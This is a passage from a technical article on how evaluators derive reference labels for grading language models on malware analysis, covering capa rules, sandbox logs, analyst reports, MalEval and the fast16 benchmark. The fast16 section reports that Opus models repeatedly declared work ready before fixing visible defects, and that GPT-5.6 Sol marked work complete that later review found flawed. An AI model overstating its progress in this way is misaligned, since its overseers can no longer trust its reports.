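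They first ran capa on the assembly and C versions of these programs, which contain the least extra code, to learn which rules match the payloads. For the shellcode, these were rules for memory that is both writable and executable, for creating a thread, and for starting a thread in such memory. They then ran capa on every build and opened each reported address in a debugger to see whether it led to their code. Some addresses did not; in the Haskell build, for example, the rule for writable and executable memory could match at an address unrelated to the payload.

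capa detected neither payload in the Rust, Go and Nim builds. Those languages add large amounts of supporting code and reach Windows functions by less direct routes than C does. Across the shellcode builds, the number of functions ranged from a handful to more than 81,000 for programs that all do the same thing. The shellcode builds that capa missed were almost exactly those that antivirus engines missed, so the missing labels are concentrated in files that are hard to analyse by any static method.

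This is a problem for anyone grading models on current malware. Apostolopoulos and colleagues note that the ransomware groups Akira and Hive moved their code to Rust, and BlackByte moved to Go. The experiment used only one build per payload and compiler, so it can't provide capa's miss rate for real Rust or Go malware. But if capa finds less in those files, a model that reads them well will make more correct claims that have no matching label, which will lower its apparent precision.

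The debugger check is worth copying because it turns a proxy label into a verified one, but it works only for matches. Apostolopoulos and colleagues could recognise a miss because they had inserted the payload themselves. In malware written by someone else, no match may mean either that capa missed the capability or that the capability is absent.

### Matches that are wrong or harmless

A large share of false matches comes from library code, which the malware's author did not write. Ballenthin and colleagues describe an early rule for `cpuid`, an instruction that reports the type of processor. Malware uses it to recognise virtual machines, but it appeared in about 15% of all executables because fast memory-copying routines use it to choose the best method. Maffia and colleagues also found this instruction in their sandbox data.

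Since version 2.0, capa has compared each function with signatures for known library code and skipped any that match. In a test on 206 samples, it recognised 28% of 186,000 functions as library code. The first signatures covered Microsoft's C and C++ libraries and six open-source projects, including OpenSSL and curl. capa treats any library function it does not recognise as the author's own code. In 2025 it still missed some standard C functions, as the match in `wmemcmp` shows.

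Text patterns cause another kind of error. Malware may search a computer for Frida, a toolkit that analysts use to inspect running programs, so capa has a rule with the pattern "frida". The pattern also matches "Friday". The issue *use word boundaries to reduce FPs when detecting strings using regular expressions* (2026) reports this error and proposes matching only whole words. Without that change, capa may wrongly label a program as detecting analysis tools because it contains the word "Friday".

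In other cases the match is correct but the technique number is misleading. Installers, like malware, create services and set programs to run at logon. Apostolopoulos and colleagues warn that their PowerShell rules for running commands and creating processes also match legitimate code. Such labels correctly describe what the code can do, but they aren't evidence that the program does anything malicious, and a model shouldn't lose points for omitting a capability that ordinary programs such as text editors also have.

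*mandiant/capa-rules*, a September 2026 index of the rule collection's open issues, lists 50, of which 17 are labelled "false positive" and 7 "false negative". Another 21 propose new rules, such as one to detect code that opens a virtual machine's devices. These counts don't measure error rates. Users can see a false match in the output but must know the sample well to notice a missing one, so false negatives are probably much more common than the 7 issues suggest.

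### Rules written by language models

Writing a rule takes an expert, so several groups have tried using language models instead. Petingola, Ding and colleagues report in *Supplier-Independent Capability Verification of Software and Firmware with AI-Driven ATT&CK Mapping* that this raised capa's coverage from 148 to 262 techniques "in experiments on 878 malware samples". An evaluator might conclude that the new rules supply 114 more kinds of reliable label.

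In the first stage of the method, a model receives at least eight signature examples for each technique from Falcon Sandbox, a commercial product, searches the web for more information, and describes how the technique would look in code. In the second stage, another model instance turns the description into a rule, with existing capa rules as examples in its prompt. A checking tool returns any format errors, and the model tries again until the rule passes or time runs out. Petingola and colleagues did this with four models, and GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini each produced 262 rules.

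The figure of 262 is therefore the number of techniques and sub-techniques that have a rule with valid syntax. It does not depend on the 878 samples, and a technique is counted even if its rules match no program or every program. The samples are also not all malware, because 385 come from capa's test collection, which includes harmless programs.

Petingola and colleagues used the samples to measure agreement with two existing sources of labels. They calculated precision and recall for each technique, then averaged over the techniques that occurred in at least five samples.

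| What they compared | Precision against hand-written capa rules | Recall against hand-written capa rules | Precision against Falcon Sandbox | Recall against Falcon Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules from the four models | 45–58% | 33–58% | 3–7% | 15–19% |
| Hand-written capa rules | | | 6% | 13% |
| Falcon Sandbox labels | 30% | 1% | | |

The comparison with hand-written rules covers 40 to 44 techniques, all of which capa already had. It doesn't cover the added techniques, which, as Petingola and colleagues point out, have no static labels to compare with. Even for the techniques capa already had, about half of the new rules' matches had no counterpart among the hand-written rules' matches. Some of these may be real capabilities that the hand-written rules miss, and others may be false matches.

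The sandbox does have labels for the added techniques, but the rules agree with it so rarely that it can't be used to tell good rules from bad. Experts' rules score 6% precision against Falcon, in the same range as the models' rules. The other 94% of the experts' matches aren't necessarily false, because a sandbox run leaves most of a program's code unexecuted. The choice of files may also have lowered agreement. Petingola and colleagues write that they discarded files with more than ten imported functions. Packed programs typically import very few, so a filter that worked as described would have kept mostly packed files, on which static rules do badly.

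Petingola and colleagues also hid SUNBURST, the backdoor from the 2020 SolarWinds attack, in a car-industry program and looked for ten classes of capability. The hand-written rules found one, and each model's rules found three. Together, the four models' rules found nine, but only three of the nine were found by more than one model's rules. They report no test on the same program without the backdoor, so some of these matches may come from the car software.

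Rules like these could help an analyst decide where to look, which is one of the uses Petingola and colleagues propose. The accuracy of the added matches as reference labels is unknown. To estimate it, someone would have to take a random sample of the matches for the added techniques and examine the code at each address, as Apostolopoulos and colleagues did for their payloads.

The table also shows that two sources of labels evaluators already use, hand-written capa rules and Falcon Sandbox, hardly agree on the same files, even when their labels come from the same catalogue. A model scored against one could get a very different result against the other.

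### capa on sandbox logs

Since version 7, capa has also accepted a sandbox report in place of a program. *Dynamic capa* (Elhamer, Ballenthin and colleagues, 2024) introduced this for the CAPE sandbox, and later releases added DRAKVUF and VMRay. capa applies mostly the same rules to the log, but the scopes are different. The smallest scope is a single call to a Windows function, with its arguments, instead of an instruction. The larger scopes are the thread, which is a sequence of calls that one part of the program makes, and the process. Each rule specifies its scope for each kind of input, for example function scope for code and thread scope for logs.

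Running capa on a log of a program's calls gets around packing, because the program has unpacked itself by the time it makes them. Elhamer and colleagues found very little when they ran capa on a packed sample's file, but got a useful list of capabilities from its log of 7,390 calls. When they unpacked the sample and ran capa again, it still found fewer capabilities than in the log, because the sample executes code that is not in the file. A model that has only the file can't know about that code, though an evaluator might see the log's fuller list as an advantage.

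Labels from a log describe observed behaviour, even though capa uses the same names for them as for capabilities. They inherit the gaps of the sandbox run, and have some of their own:

- CAPE does not record calls to .NET, a Microsoft platform on which much malware runs. A rule for checking whether a file exists can match the ordinary Windows call in a log but not its .NET equivalent. Version 9 added a warning for such samples.
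- Logs contain no instructions. One of the open issues concerns a rule for hiding a window from the taskbar, which claims to support logs but requires a particular type of instruction in every variant. It can never match a log.
- A thread may make thousands of calls, so a rule with thread scope can match on calls that have nothing to do with each other. This is the `wmemcmp` problem again.

Version 9 dealt with the last of these by adding a scope called "span of calls". capa moves a window along a thread's calls, and all the features have to occur within it. For example, a rule for reading a file can look for open, read and close calls that occur near each other. In version 9.1 the maintainers changed many rules to use this scope better. That should reduce false matches, although the release notes contain no measurements. The changed rules will also miss any capability whose calls are further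 apart than the window.

### Why the rule version matters

The capa rules keep changing, so the same file can have different labels in different months. Version 8 added 54 rules, more than 40 of them for separate ways a program can make itself run again after a reboot. Most went into the "nursery", which holds rules the maintainers don't yet consider finished. If a model correctly named one of those restart methods, its answer could have been scored as a false positive against version 7.4's labels and as correct against version 8's.

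capa's rule set has continued to grow, and Google Threat Intelligence's *May 18th, 2026* (2026) announced 26 new rules. Google's platform runs capa on every Windows and Linux program it receives and displays the matches under the heading "Behavior". Evaluators who copy labels from there may mistake them for sandbox observations, or count capa and the platform as two sources that confirm each other. The labels also depend on which rules were in use at the time.

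A new version of the rules may change a model's score even if the model's answer stays the same. Suppose an older rule set finds five of Magpie's eight capabilities, missing the screenshots, the reading of saved passwords and the sending of those passwords. It also produces two false labels, one for RC4 because of `wmemcmp` and one for detecting analysis tools because Magpie's code contains the word "Friday". The model that made ten claims, seven of them correct, matches four of these seven labels, so its apparent precision is 40% and its apparent recall 57%. A newer rule set removes both false labels and adds the screenshots and the reading of passwords. The same answer now matches six of seven labels, which raises its apparent precision to 60% and its apparent recall to 86%.

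Two published scores are comparable only if the evaluators used the same rules, or if somebody runs the newer rules on the older study's samples. Users can update the rules separately from capa itself, so the evaluator should record the exact version of the rule collection as well as capa's version number. The evaluator should also record the disassembler, whether capa read the file or a log, and whether anyone had unpacked or annotated the file first. It also helps to save the complete output with the address of every match, because the default display leaves out rules that matched only as parts of other rules, and the addresses are needed to check a disputed label against the code.

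## Taking labels from analyst reports

A capa match or a sandbox entry covers one small action, while analysts can explain in their reports what the actions accomplish together. For example, they can explain that a program reads saved passwords in order to send them to a server. They can also describe a command that no sandbox run triggered and no capa rule covers. But they write for defenders trying to understand an attack, so one report often covers several files, the e-mail that delivered them and the people behind them. An evaluator who wants labels for a single file has to pick out the statements that apply to it, and can make mistakes at every step.

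### From a report to a list of labels

Suppose a security company has published a report on Magpie, an invented sample. The appendix lists hashes for three files: a downloader that arrived by e-mail, Magpie itself, and a newer version of Magpie. The evaluator has only the second file.

| Step | Passage in the report | Careless label for Magpie | The mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the report to the file by hash | "It copies itself to other machines" | Spreads to other machines | Only the newer version does this |
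| Separate the stages | "On arrival, it looks for antivirus software" | Looks for antivirus software | The downloader does this before Magpie reaches the computer |
| Extract the claims | "Unlike the group's earlier tools, Magpie does not encrypt files" | Encrypts files | The evaluator lost the "not" |
| Drop claims about the wider campaign | "They read the firm's mail for a month" | Reads e-mail | The operators did this themselves with stolen passwords |
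| Record what the author examined | A table of techniques that includes keylogging | Records keystrokes | The author copied the table from a sandbox, where a text box in the installer had triggered the signature |

The report also correctly describes five of Magpie's eight capabilities: it runs at logon, contacts its server, reads saved passwords, sends them, and takes screenshots. A careless evaluator therefore ends up with ten labels, five of them false. The model that made ten claims about Magpie, seven of them correct, has a true precision of 70%. Against the ten labels, its apparent precision is 80%, because five of its correct claims and all three of its false claims match a label. Against only the five correct labels, its apparent precision is 50%, because the report omits two capabilities that the model correctly claimed. Careful extraction removes the false labels, but it can't add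 the missing capabilities.

#### Matching the file

Joyce and colleagues set rules for the matching step when they built MOTIF, a dataset of Windows malware with family names taken from published reports. They reviewed every public report, thousands in all, that 14 security organisations released between January 2016 and January 2021. They kept a report only if it contained a detailed technical analysis, gave the hashes of the samples and clearly tied them to families, and was free to read without registration. Of these reports, 644 met the conditions and had at least one labelled hash.

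They also left out lists of 50 or more samples, unless the analysis was detailed enough to suggest that somebody had looked at every file. This rule matters even more for behaviour labels, because a hash in an appendix shows only that the report's author connected the file with the attack. The author may have done so only because the file contacted the same server, and may never have opened it.

A report may give the hash of a file that an evaluator cannot obtain. The reports in MOTIF contained hashes but not files, to avoid spreading live malware, and the researchers could not obtain many of the files. They started with 4,369 labelled hashes and ended with 3,095 files, after also dropping everything that was not a Windows program. They set two header fields to zero in the copies they distribute so that the files cannot run. This changes each file's hash, so an evaluator has to look up the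 original hash to find the matching report, and needs the original file for a sandbox run.

#### Separating the stages and extracting claims

In MOTIF, a file that downloads, launches or loads a piece of malware does not belong to that malware's family, but a plug-in or module does. Evaluators need an equally explicit rule for which behaviours to attribute to a file. If a file carries its next stage inside it, a model could in principle find that stage's code, so it is reasonable to include the stage's capabilities and mark them as belonging to the embedded part. If the file has to fetch the next stage from a server, those capabilities belong to a different file.

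The evaluator should store each extracted claim with its source sentence. Hedges matter as much as negations, because "appears to support screenshots" is weaker evidence than a description of the screenshot function. Software that assigns ATT&CK technique IDs to a report's text adds its own errors.

#### Recording what the author examined

The last step takes the most judgement, because authors often don't explain how they know something. A code address or a reprinted function suggests that the author read the code. A bare list of technique numbers at the end of a report may come straight from a sandbox. In the Magpie example, the evaluator would have counted the sandbox's keylogging error twice, once as a sandbox label and once as an expert's finding that seemed to confirm it.

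A language model may also have written the report. Red Sky Alliance's *Automated LLM Malware Analysis* describes a system at the security company SentinelOne in which Claude agents, one for each reverse-engineering tool, pass their findings to another agent that writes the report. Combining several tools may well make such reports better than the output of any single tool, but they are still a model's interpretation of the file. Each label should therefore include a note of how its report was made, if the publisher discloses it.

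### What analysts leave out, and which malware they choose

Analyst reports tend to leave out behavior that doesn't help defenders find or block the malware. The Magpie report includes the server's address and how the program survives a restart, because defenders can use both. Reading the computer's name is little help for detection, since harmless programs do that too. A model that lists everything the code can do will therefore make many true claims with no matching label. This may be why reviewers confirmed many techniques that the expert reports on two of Xuan and colleagues' samples did not mention.

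When a malware family is already well known, analysts also tend to describe what has changed and leave out the rest or link to an earlier post. An analyst might spend three pages on how the newer Magpie spreads and one line on its password theft, even though that is still its purpose. Similarly, most of the short family descriptions in MOTIF give a category, such as ransomware, and one noteworthy fact, such as an interesting capability or the language the malware was written in. An evaluator can recover some of the missing behaviour from older reports on the same family, but then has to check that the old code is still present in the new file.

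Companies and agencies report on the malware they find important. Joyce and colleagues noticed that Fortinet wrote mainly about cybercrime, especially ransomware, while the American agency CISA wrote almost exclusively about state-sponsored malware. Of MOTIF's 3,095 files, 974 came from malware linked to 42 groups or campaigns behind targeted attacks, and 576 were ransomware. Adware rarely appeared. Droppers and downloaders, which deliver other malware, often featured in the reports but rarely had a family name, so few entered the dataset.

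A model's average score on samples from analyst reports is an average over malware that interested security companies. It could be lower than the score on everyday malware, since targeted attacks often involve more elaborate code. It could also be higher, because the model's training data may include text about famous families, or even the report itself.

Reports can also depend on one another. Joyce and colleagues found no case in which two reports disagreed about a sample's family, but some later authors may have adopted the name from an earlier post. Claims about behaviour could be copied in the same way. If four companies repeat a claim that one analyst made after reading the code, an evaluator who counts reports will count that analysis five times. It is better to trace each claim back to whoever examined the file.

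### Family names from antivirus products

Since few samples have a report of their own, evaluators often copy the behaviour documented for a sample's family, as Qian and colleagues did. They can easily get a family name from antivirus products, which name the malware they detect, and services such as VirusTotal scan a file with dozens of these products at once. If the name is wrong, every label copied from the family's list is suspect. MOTIF's family names come from analysts' reports, so researchers can use it to measure how often antivirus names are wrong.

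Joyce and colleagues collected VirusTotal results for all 3,095 files in August 2021 and counted which family most of the products named.

| Result of the majority vote | Files |
|---|---|
| Correct family | 1,178 |
| Wrong family | 719 |
| No majority | 1,198 |

Researchers usually discard files without a majority, and accuracy on the remaining files was 62.10%. Only 38% of all the files received the right name. Excluding malware linked to targeted attacks raised accuracy among the files with a majority only to 68.11%, so unusual espionage tools don't explain most of the errors.

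MOTIF also tested AVClass, a popular tool that cleans up the names from different antivirus products, merges known aliases and picks the most common result. It was right for 46.78% of the files. Replacing its list of aliases with MOTIF's own raised this to 50.6%. Aliases are a difficulty, since the 454 families had 968 between them, including 15 for WannaCry, but most of the errors were already in the antivirus results. In 577 cases, no product had given the correct family. Products often named a related family, the group behind the attack, the packer or even the programming language instead.

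AVClass had scored much higher in earlier tests, such as 95.4% precision on the Android dataset Drebin. Drebin's labels came from an antivirus majority vote, which closely resembles what AVClass does, so Joyce and colleagues think the result was artificially high. The earlier tests also measured grouping instead of naming, so a tool could give every file in a family the same wrong name and still group them perfectly. On MOTIF, AVClass had a grouping precision of 76% although more than half of its names were wrong.

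These figures describe how 2021 products performed on a deliberately difficult collection, with many small families and related variants. Accuracy on common malware is probably higher. But evaluators who copy behaviour from family pages should at least find a report that assigns their exact hash to that family, and should treat an antivirus name alone as a lead.

### MalEval and its Android reports

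Zheng and colleagues used reports to label behaviour directly in MalEval, a benchmark of 230 malicious Android apps whose current version appeared in October 2026. They began with 4,534 samples from MalRadar, a collection of Android malware, and excluded those whose reports mixed unlabelled variants of a family. They kept samples that they could download and that had a detailed report on a single family, then removed some from the most common categories. This left 200 apps, and they added 30 more recent ones from Malpedia, a catalogue of malware families.

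Comparing the reports with model output requires both to be in the same form, so GPT-5 broke each report into pieces of evidence with three parts: an action, the thing it affects, and a target. Stealing financial data from a banking app, for example, becomes (STEAL, FINANCIAL_DATA, FINANCIAL_APP). GPT-5 also assigned each report broader behaviours from a list of 12, such as privacy stealing or remote control. Four researchers reviewed the results and corrected 28 label errors by consensus.

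That review makes the conversion from report to label more trustworthy, but it would not normally correct an omission in a vendor's report. The fixed vocabulary may also lack terms for behaviours that no analyst wrote about, because the researchers collected its terms from 42 of the reports and extended them with the other 20 until they covered every piece of evidence.

Zheng and colleagues matched apps to reports by hash, but they had only 62 reports for the 230 apps, so several apps of one family often share a set of labels. If one version can intercept text messages and another cannot, both may be labelled as able to. Excluding reports on mixed variants reduces this problem, and the researchers leave differences between variants to future work.

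#### The four tasks

MalEval starts by finding the functions that an app can reach when it runs. The model under test summarises each one, taking into account the functions that call it and that it calls, and rates how sensitive it is. Up to 300 of the highest-rated summaries then go back to the same model, which writes a structured report. Zheng and colleagues score four parts of this work:

- **Function prioritisation** tests whether the model finds the important code. The researchers remove the 10% of summaries that the model rated most sensitive, replace them with lower-rated ones, and measure how much its evidence score falls.
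- **Evidence attribution** compares the model's three-part evidence with the evidence from the analysts' report, and checks whether the functions it cites exist and support its claims.
- **Behavioural synthesis** compares the broader behaviours and has three other language models grade the report as a whole.
- **Sample discrimination** asks whether the app is malicious and, if so, which of six categories it belongs to. For this task, 25 harmless apps play the part of false alarms.

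Several scores are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and are high only when both are high. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Evidence F1 | Cited functions support the claim | Behaviour F1 | Harmless apps cleared | Malware recognised | Category F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 58 | 36 | 41 | 78 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 12 | 78 | 50 | 59 | 92 | 15 |
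| Qwen3 32B | 20 | 83 | 55 | 46 | 98 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27 | 87 | 61 | 60 | 96 | 25 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19 | 69 | 55 | 36 | 97 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 92 | 67 | 48 | 98 | 29 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30 | 87 | 60 | 88 | 90 | 33 |

On the prioritisation task, removing the top summaries lowered the evidence score by 1 point for Llama and by 12 points for Claude. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do, but they are more useful for studying labels taken from reports.

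#### What the evidence scores measure

The gap between the first two columns is the most interesting result. The judges, which were also language models, found that the functions Gemini cited supported its claims 92% of the time, yet its evidence F1 was only 24%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models recognise suspicious functions but fail to combine them into the correct evidence. Some of the unmatched claims may also be true but missing from the analysts' reports. Both explanations are probably partly right, but the scores don't show how much each contributes. Finding out would require checking a sample of the unmatched claims against the code.

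Zheng and colleagues reviewed 350 model reports by hand, covering 50 malicious apps and all seven models. They classified each failure by the earliest point at which the reasoning broke down. Of the failures, 34% missed the decisive evidence, 24% failed to connect the evidence, 36% chose the wrong category, and only 2.6% were unsupported claims of malicious behaviour. Unsupported claims came last in the scheme, so a report that missed the decisive evidence and also invented something would count only as missing evidence. The 2.6% figure therefore doesn't show that models rarely invent behaviour.

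Some labels describe behaviour that was missing from the models' input. MalEval's software reads the main code of an Android app, but not native code (compiled machine code that some apps include), scripts in web pages, or code that the app loads while running. The analysts were not limited to the main code. This may partly explain why the three strongest models miscategorised 97% to 100% of the rootkit apps, which take over a phone by gaining full system privileges. Rootkit apps often keep the exploit in native code, and 12 of the 32 were packed.

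The matching rule is also more lenient than it appears, because the target never affects the result. A matching action is worth 0.6, a matching asset 0.3 and a matching target 0.1, and a pair counts as a match if it scores at least 0.8. Action and asset together score 0.9, while no other two parts score more than 0.7. In one of the published examples, the analysts' evidence is a payload downloaded from the attackers' server and the model's is a payload downloaded to the file system, yet the two count as a match. The rule is sensible if the evaluator cares only about what the app does, but a high score would not show that a model knows where stolen data goes.

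### When the obvious reading is wrong

In the cases so far, the analysts' central conclusion was right, and the errors were omissions or claims attached to the wrong file. With fast16, a Windows toolkit from 2005, most experts initially got the central conclusion wrong. SentinelLabs, SentinelOne's research group, turned its own investigation of fast16 into a benchmark, which Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade and Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro published in July 2026 as *Sol Searching*. The threat-intelligence company Red Sky Alliance reposted the account in *Beyond Vulnerability Discovery*.

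The main file, `svcmgmt.exe`, looks like a malicious Windows service with two embedded components. What they do together becomes clear only from encrypted Lua scripts. The toolkit also includes a driver, code that runs in the core of Windows, with 101 rules for finding particular byte patterns in other programs and changing the code there. An analyst can easily mistake it for a rootkit that hides files. The driver targeted LS-DYNA, an engineering simulation package, to sabotage the high-precision calculations used to model nuclear weapons.

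When Vitaly Kamluk presented the discovery at Black Hat Asia, he said that DeepSeek Reasoner, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.2 Reasoning and Opus 4.6 had all failed to analyse the file on their own. At best they concluded that it was a rootkit, as did most human reverse engineers when they first saw it. An evaluator who took the reference label from one of those first readings would have marked "rootkit" as correct. A model that discovered the sabotage would have received a false positive for it and a false negative for not calling the file a rootkit. Agreement among analysts, or between analysts and models, would not have exposed the error, because the same features misled them all.

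Kamluk needed three weeks of dedicated work to get the right answer. With Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as assistants, a less experienced reverse engineer could do it in eight to ten hours.

#### Eight stages

For the benchmark, each model worked in an isolated environment with the disassembler IDA Pro and no network access. It had to rename variables, correct data types, extract hidden components and add its findings to IDA's database for the file. It could describe how the program works only once its database was approved, and it had to tie each claim to a specific address or artefact. The researchers chose this format because a model can write a plausible report from a few clues without understanding the code.

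| Stage | New material | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The main file and analysis templates | Annotate the file and its components, identify the patching engine and write an analysis |
| 2 | An LS-DYNA installer | Work out whether and how fast16 would change this software |
| 3 | More versions of LS-DYNA | Recognise that most of them are not effective targets |
| 4 | Two other programs, PKPM and MOHID | Recognise that they are unsuitable as targets |
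| 5 | Parts of ANSYS AUTODYN, another simulation program | Test Symantec's claim that a version the researchers did not yet have could be the target |
| 6 | Public reports and commentary from five sources | Compare each claim with the evidence and mark where they agree or differ |
| 7 | Examples of excellent threat reports | Write a report fit for publication |
| 8 | New parts of AUTODYN | Reconsider the earlier claims and carry any change through the whole analysis |

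In stage 6 the model receives claims from SentinelLabs itself, Symantec, David Albright, Ruben Santamarta and an account called @rhizomaticthot. It has to settle disagreements using the evidence it has recovered from the file, not by counting sources or choosing the best-known name. Evaluators could check their own labels the same way, marking each claim in a report as supported by the code, contradicted by it, or impossible to settle from the file alone. The claim about AUTODYN was in the last group until the researchers obtained more of that software for stage 8.

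#### Results

GPT-5.5 worked for up to two days without interruption and made careful improvements, but never completed stage 1. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had a single run on a $100 budget. It lost 113 embedded functions from its database and restored them from a backup, and the researchers rated its result as a decent attempt at stage 1. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 got further but did not finish, and repeatedly declared work ready before fixing visible defects. All three runs of GPT-5.6 Sol, at different effort settings, completed all eight stages.

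Sol also made the kind of mistake that people can make when they take labels from capa. It found that some of fast16's 101 rules matched MOHID and PKPM as well as LS-DYNA, which come from a similar line of Fortran software, and proposed that fast16 might be a general compatibility component rather than a sabotage tool. The matches were real, but when Sol checked what the rules would do after matching, it found a meaningful sequence of changes only in LS-DYNA. In the other two it found scattered fragments, often in generic compiler code. Sol then withdrew the theory, kept the measurements, and marked the theory as rejected so that later work would not rely on it. Guerrero-Saade and Bernadett-Shapiro had made similar observations in their own investigation, and write that Sol found better grounds for the correction than they had.

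SentinelOne's *AI vs AI* (2026), a webinar announcement, says that two of six model families had completed the benchmark by September, but does not name them. It also mentions a run in which automated checks reported "no failures" on a wrong conclusion. Automated checks can confirm that an address exists or that a count adds up, but they could all pass on a well-documented database whose author wrongly concluded that fast16 is a rootkit.

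#### The operator's part

Without a fixed answer key, the researchers judged whether a model made sound decisions with the evidence it had and how long it kept doing so as the investigation grew. A human operator set the objective, decided when to release new evidence, approved or rejected the work and pointed out important blind spots. The Opus models needed the operator to challenge them at important points. In its runs, Sol marked work as complete, but later review found real problems in it. "Completed all eight stages" therefore describes a model working with a skilled supervisor, and the Red Sky Alliance repost acknowledges that the operator's involvement was consequential throughout.

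This is a reasonable way to grade an analysis that took an expert weeks, but it makes the results hard to compare. A more helpful operator could help a weaker model pass a stage, so anyone who repeats the exercise should record every intervention and apply the same limits to each model. SentinelLabs carried out the original investigation, designed the stages and approved the work, so an error in its understanding of fast16 could affect all three. Outside experts could reduce that risk by approving the databases without knowing which model produced them.

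SentinelLabs has published the annotated databases from one of Sol's runs, which several models had criticised and refined, so that others can check them against the file. The databases are more detailed than almost any analyst's report, but SentinelLabs does not claim they are perfect. Evaluators who use them as reference labels without checking them against the file will be grading new models against an older model's work.

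## Expressing the labels in a common list of attack techniques

Sandbox traces, capa rules and analyst reports rarely describe the same behaviour in the same words. When Magpie, the invented password stealer, sets itself to run at logon, the sandbox log contains a write to a registry key, capa prints a rule name, the analyst writes that the program "survives a restart", and the model under test uses its own phrase. Evaluators translate all four into the ATT&CK technique T1547.001, Registry Run Keys / Startup Folder, so that a script can compute precision and recall by comparing technique IDs.

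Translating the labels into technique numbers discards detail. Fast16's tampering with nuclear-weapons calculations would probably become T1565, Data Manipulation, which also covers a program that alters payment records. Translation also adds errors, because somebody has to choose the technique number and the right choice is often debatable.

### Which technique fits

MITRE describes T1547 as configuring system settings so that a program runs automatically at boot or logon, and T1053 as abusing task scheduling to run malicious code once or repeatedly. Suppose Magpie creates a scheduled task that starts it at logon, instead of using the registry. Both descriptions fit. Most labellers would choose T1053, because Magpie uses the Windows task scheduler. If a model answers T1547, exact matching counts a false positive for T1547 and a false negative for T1053, even though the answer correctly describes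 what the program does.

A single sentence in a report can fit more than one technique. *SoK* (Büchel, Paladini and colleagues, 2025), a review of software that extracts techniques from threat reports, gives the example of T1547.001, which covers autostart entries, and T1112, Modify Registry. Adding an autostart entry to the registry also modifies the registry, and even a human expert may be unable to distinguish the two techniques from a single sentence alone. *Modeling Semantic Ambiguity* (Meng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives another example: "The adversary acquired administrative credentials from the server." One expert might read this as T1003, which covers extracting credentials from the operating system, and another as T1552, which covers credentials left in an insecure place.

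When the evidence shows the mechanism, the evaluator can use it to choose the technique. If two official descriptions still fit, the evaluator can store both technique numbers as acceptable answers for that behaviour and count either as a single hit.

Techniques also differ in how much a labeller needs to know about a program's purpose. A program that gets a list of running processes from Windows shows T1057, Process Discovery, whatever it does with the list. That label is easy to verify, but it would also apply to a task manager. T1074, Data Staged, means gathering data in one place before stealing it, so saving a file is not enough. Xuan and colleagues describe a function that extracts browser cookies and writes them to a file. A model that saw only this function rejected T1074 because nothing in it showed that the file would later leave the computer. Xuan and colleagues count this as a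 miss because the missing evidence is elsewhere in the program.

A sandbox can produce the same miss if the server is down and the malware never sends the file. Evaluators should therefore write down what evidence a label requires for each technique that depends on purpose. For T1074, that could be a path in the code from the saved file to a function that sends it.

A model can understand what code does and still choose the wrong technique numbers. Xuan and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, the function that removes security software's hooks. It recognised the removal and correctly named T1562, Impair Defenses. It also named four techniques that they judged wrong, so its precision was 20%. One of the four was T1070, Indicator Removal, which requires the attacker to delete or alter traces such as logs.

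### Parent techniques and sub-techniques

ATT&CK divides many techniques into sub-techniques. For example, T1059, Command and Scripting Interpreter, covers all command languages, and T1059.001 covers only PowerShell. Evaluators often drop the part after the dot, which is called rolling up. Meng and colleagues rolled up their labels because in one of their test sets 34.7% of the sub-techniques had a single example and 72.7% had five or fewer, so rare labels would have dominated the average.

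Rolling sub-techniques up to their parent techniques also hides mistakes. Suppose a sample's reference labels are PowerShell (T1059.001), the Windows command shell (T1059.003) and an autostart entry (T1547.001), and a model names PowerShell, Visual Basic (T1059.005) and the autostart entry. Both lists roll up to T1059 and T1547, so the model gets a perfect score even though it missed the command shell and wrongly named Visual Basic.

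| Rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 67% | 67% |
| Half a point for the right parent with the wrong sub-technique | 83% | 83% |
| Roll everything up to the parent | 100% | 100% |

The last row no longer shows the error, and its reference has two labels instead of three. Half credit is a reasonable compromise for neighbouring script languages, but not for every pair of sibling sub-techniques. For example, T1053.003 is cron, a scheduler for Unix-like systems, so a model that reports it for a Windows program has made a real mistake.

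If the reference contains only a parent technique such as T1059, a more specific answer should get full credit, because the labeller may have stopped at the parent. It is best to publish both the exact and the rolled-up score. A large difference between them means the model tends to find the right kind of behaviour but get the variant wrong.

### Numbers that expire

MITRE revises the catalogue about twice a year. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the current version is 20, released on 13 October 2026. Its Enterprise part, which covers Windows and other business systems, has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, and its Mobile part has 78 techniques and 47 sub-techniques.

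Published studies use older versions of ATT&CK. *CTI-HAL* (Della Penna, Natella and colleagues, 2025) lists versions from 7.0 to 15.1 in its survey of 16 earlier datasets. *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (Ryan, Noor and colleagues, 2026) used version 17.1, with 211 Enterprise techniques. If a model correctly names a technique that MITRE added after the version used for the labels, its answer is scored as a false positive.

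MITRE retires a technique's number by revoking the technique if another replaces it, or deprecating it if none does. A deprecation can be reversed. In version 20, MITRE restored a Mobile technique that had last appeared in version 11.

Version 19 caused the most trouble. MITRE split the tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment, as the April edition of its *Updates* (2026) describes. (A tactic is the attacker's goal, such as staying hidden, and each technique belongs to at least one.) The security company Elastic had to flag its customers' affected detection rules, including those labeled T1562 or one of the sub-techniques that MITRE merged into T1685 (*Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*). Xuan and colleagues labeled the hook-removing function T1562 in February 2026. A model that gives the replacement number today would be marked wrong against their published label,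 although both numbers describe the same act.

Evaluators can avoid this by converting the reference and the model's answers to the same version before scoring. MITRE publishes a machine-readable list of changes with each release. Converting from old to new works best, because once several numbers have merged, evaluators can recover the original only by going back to the sample. They also need to reassign any Defense Evasion tactic label, since it now has two possible successors. Evaluators should count numbers that never existed in any version separately, as errors by the model.

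### How far products and people agree

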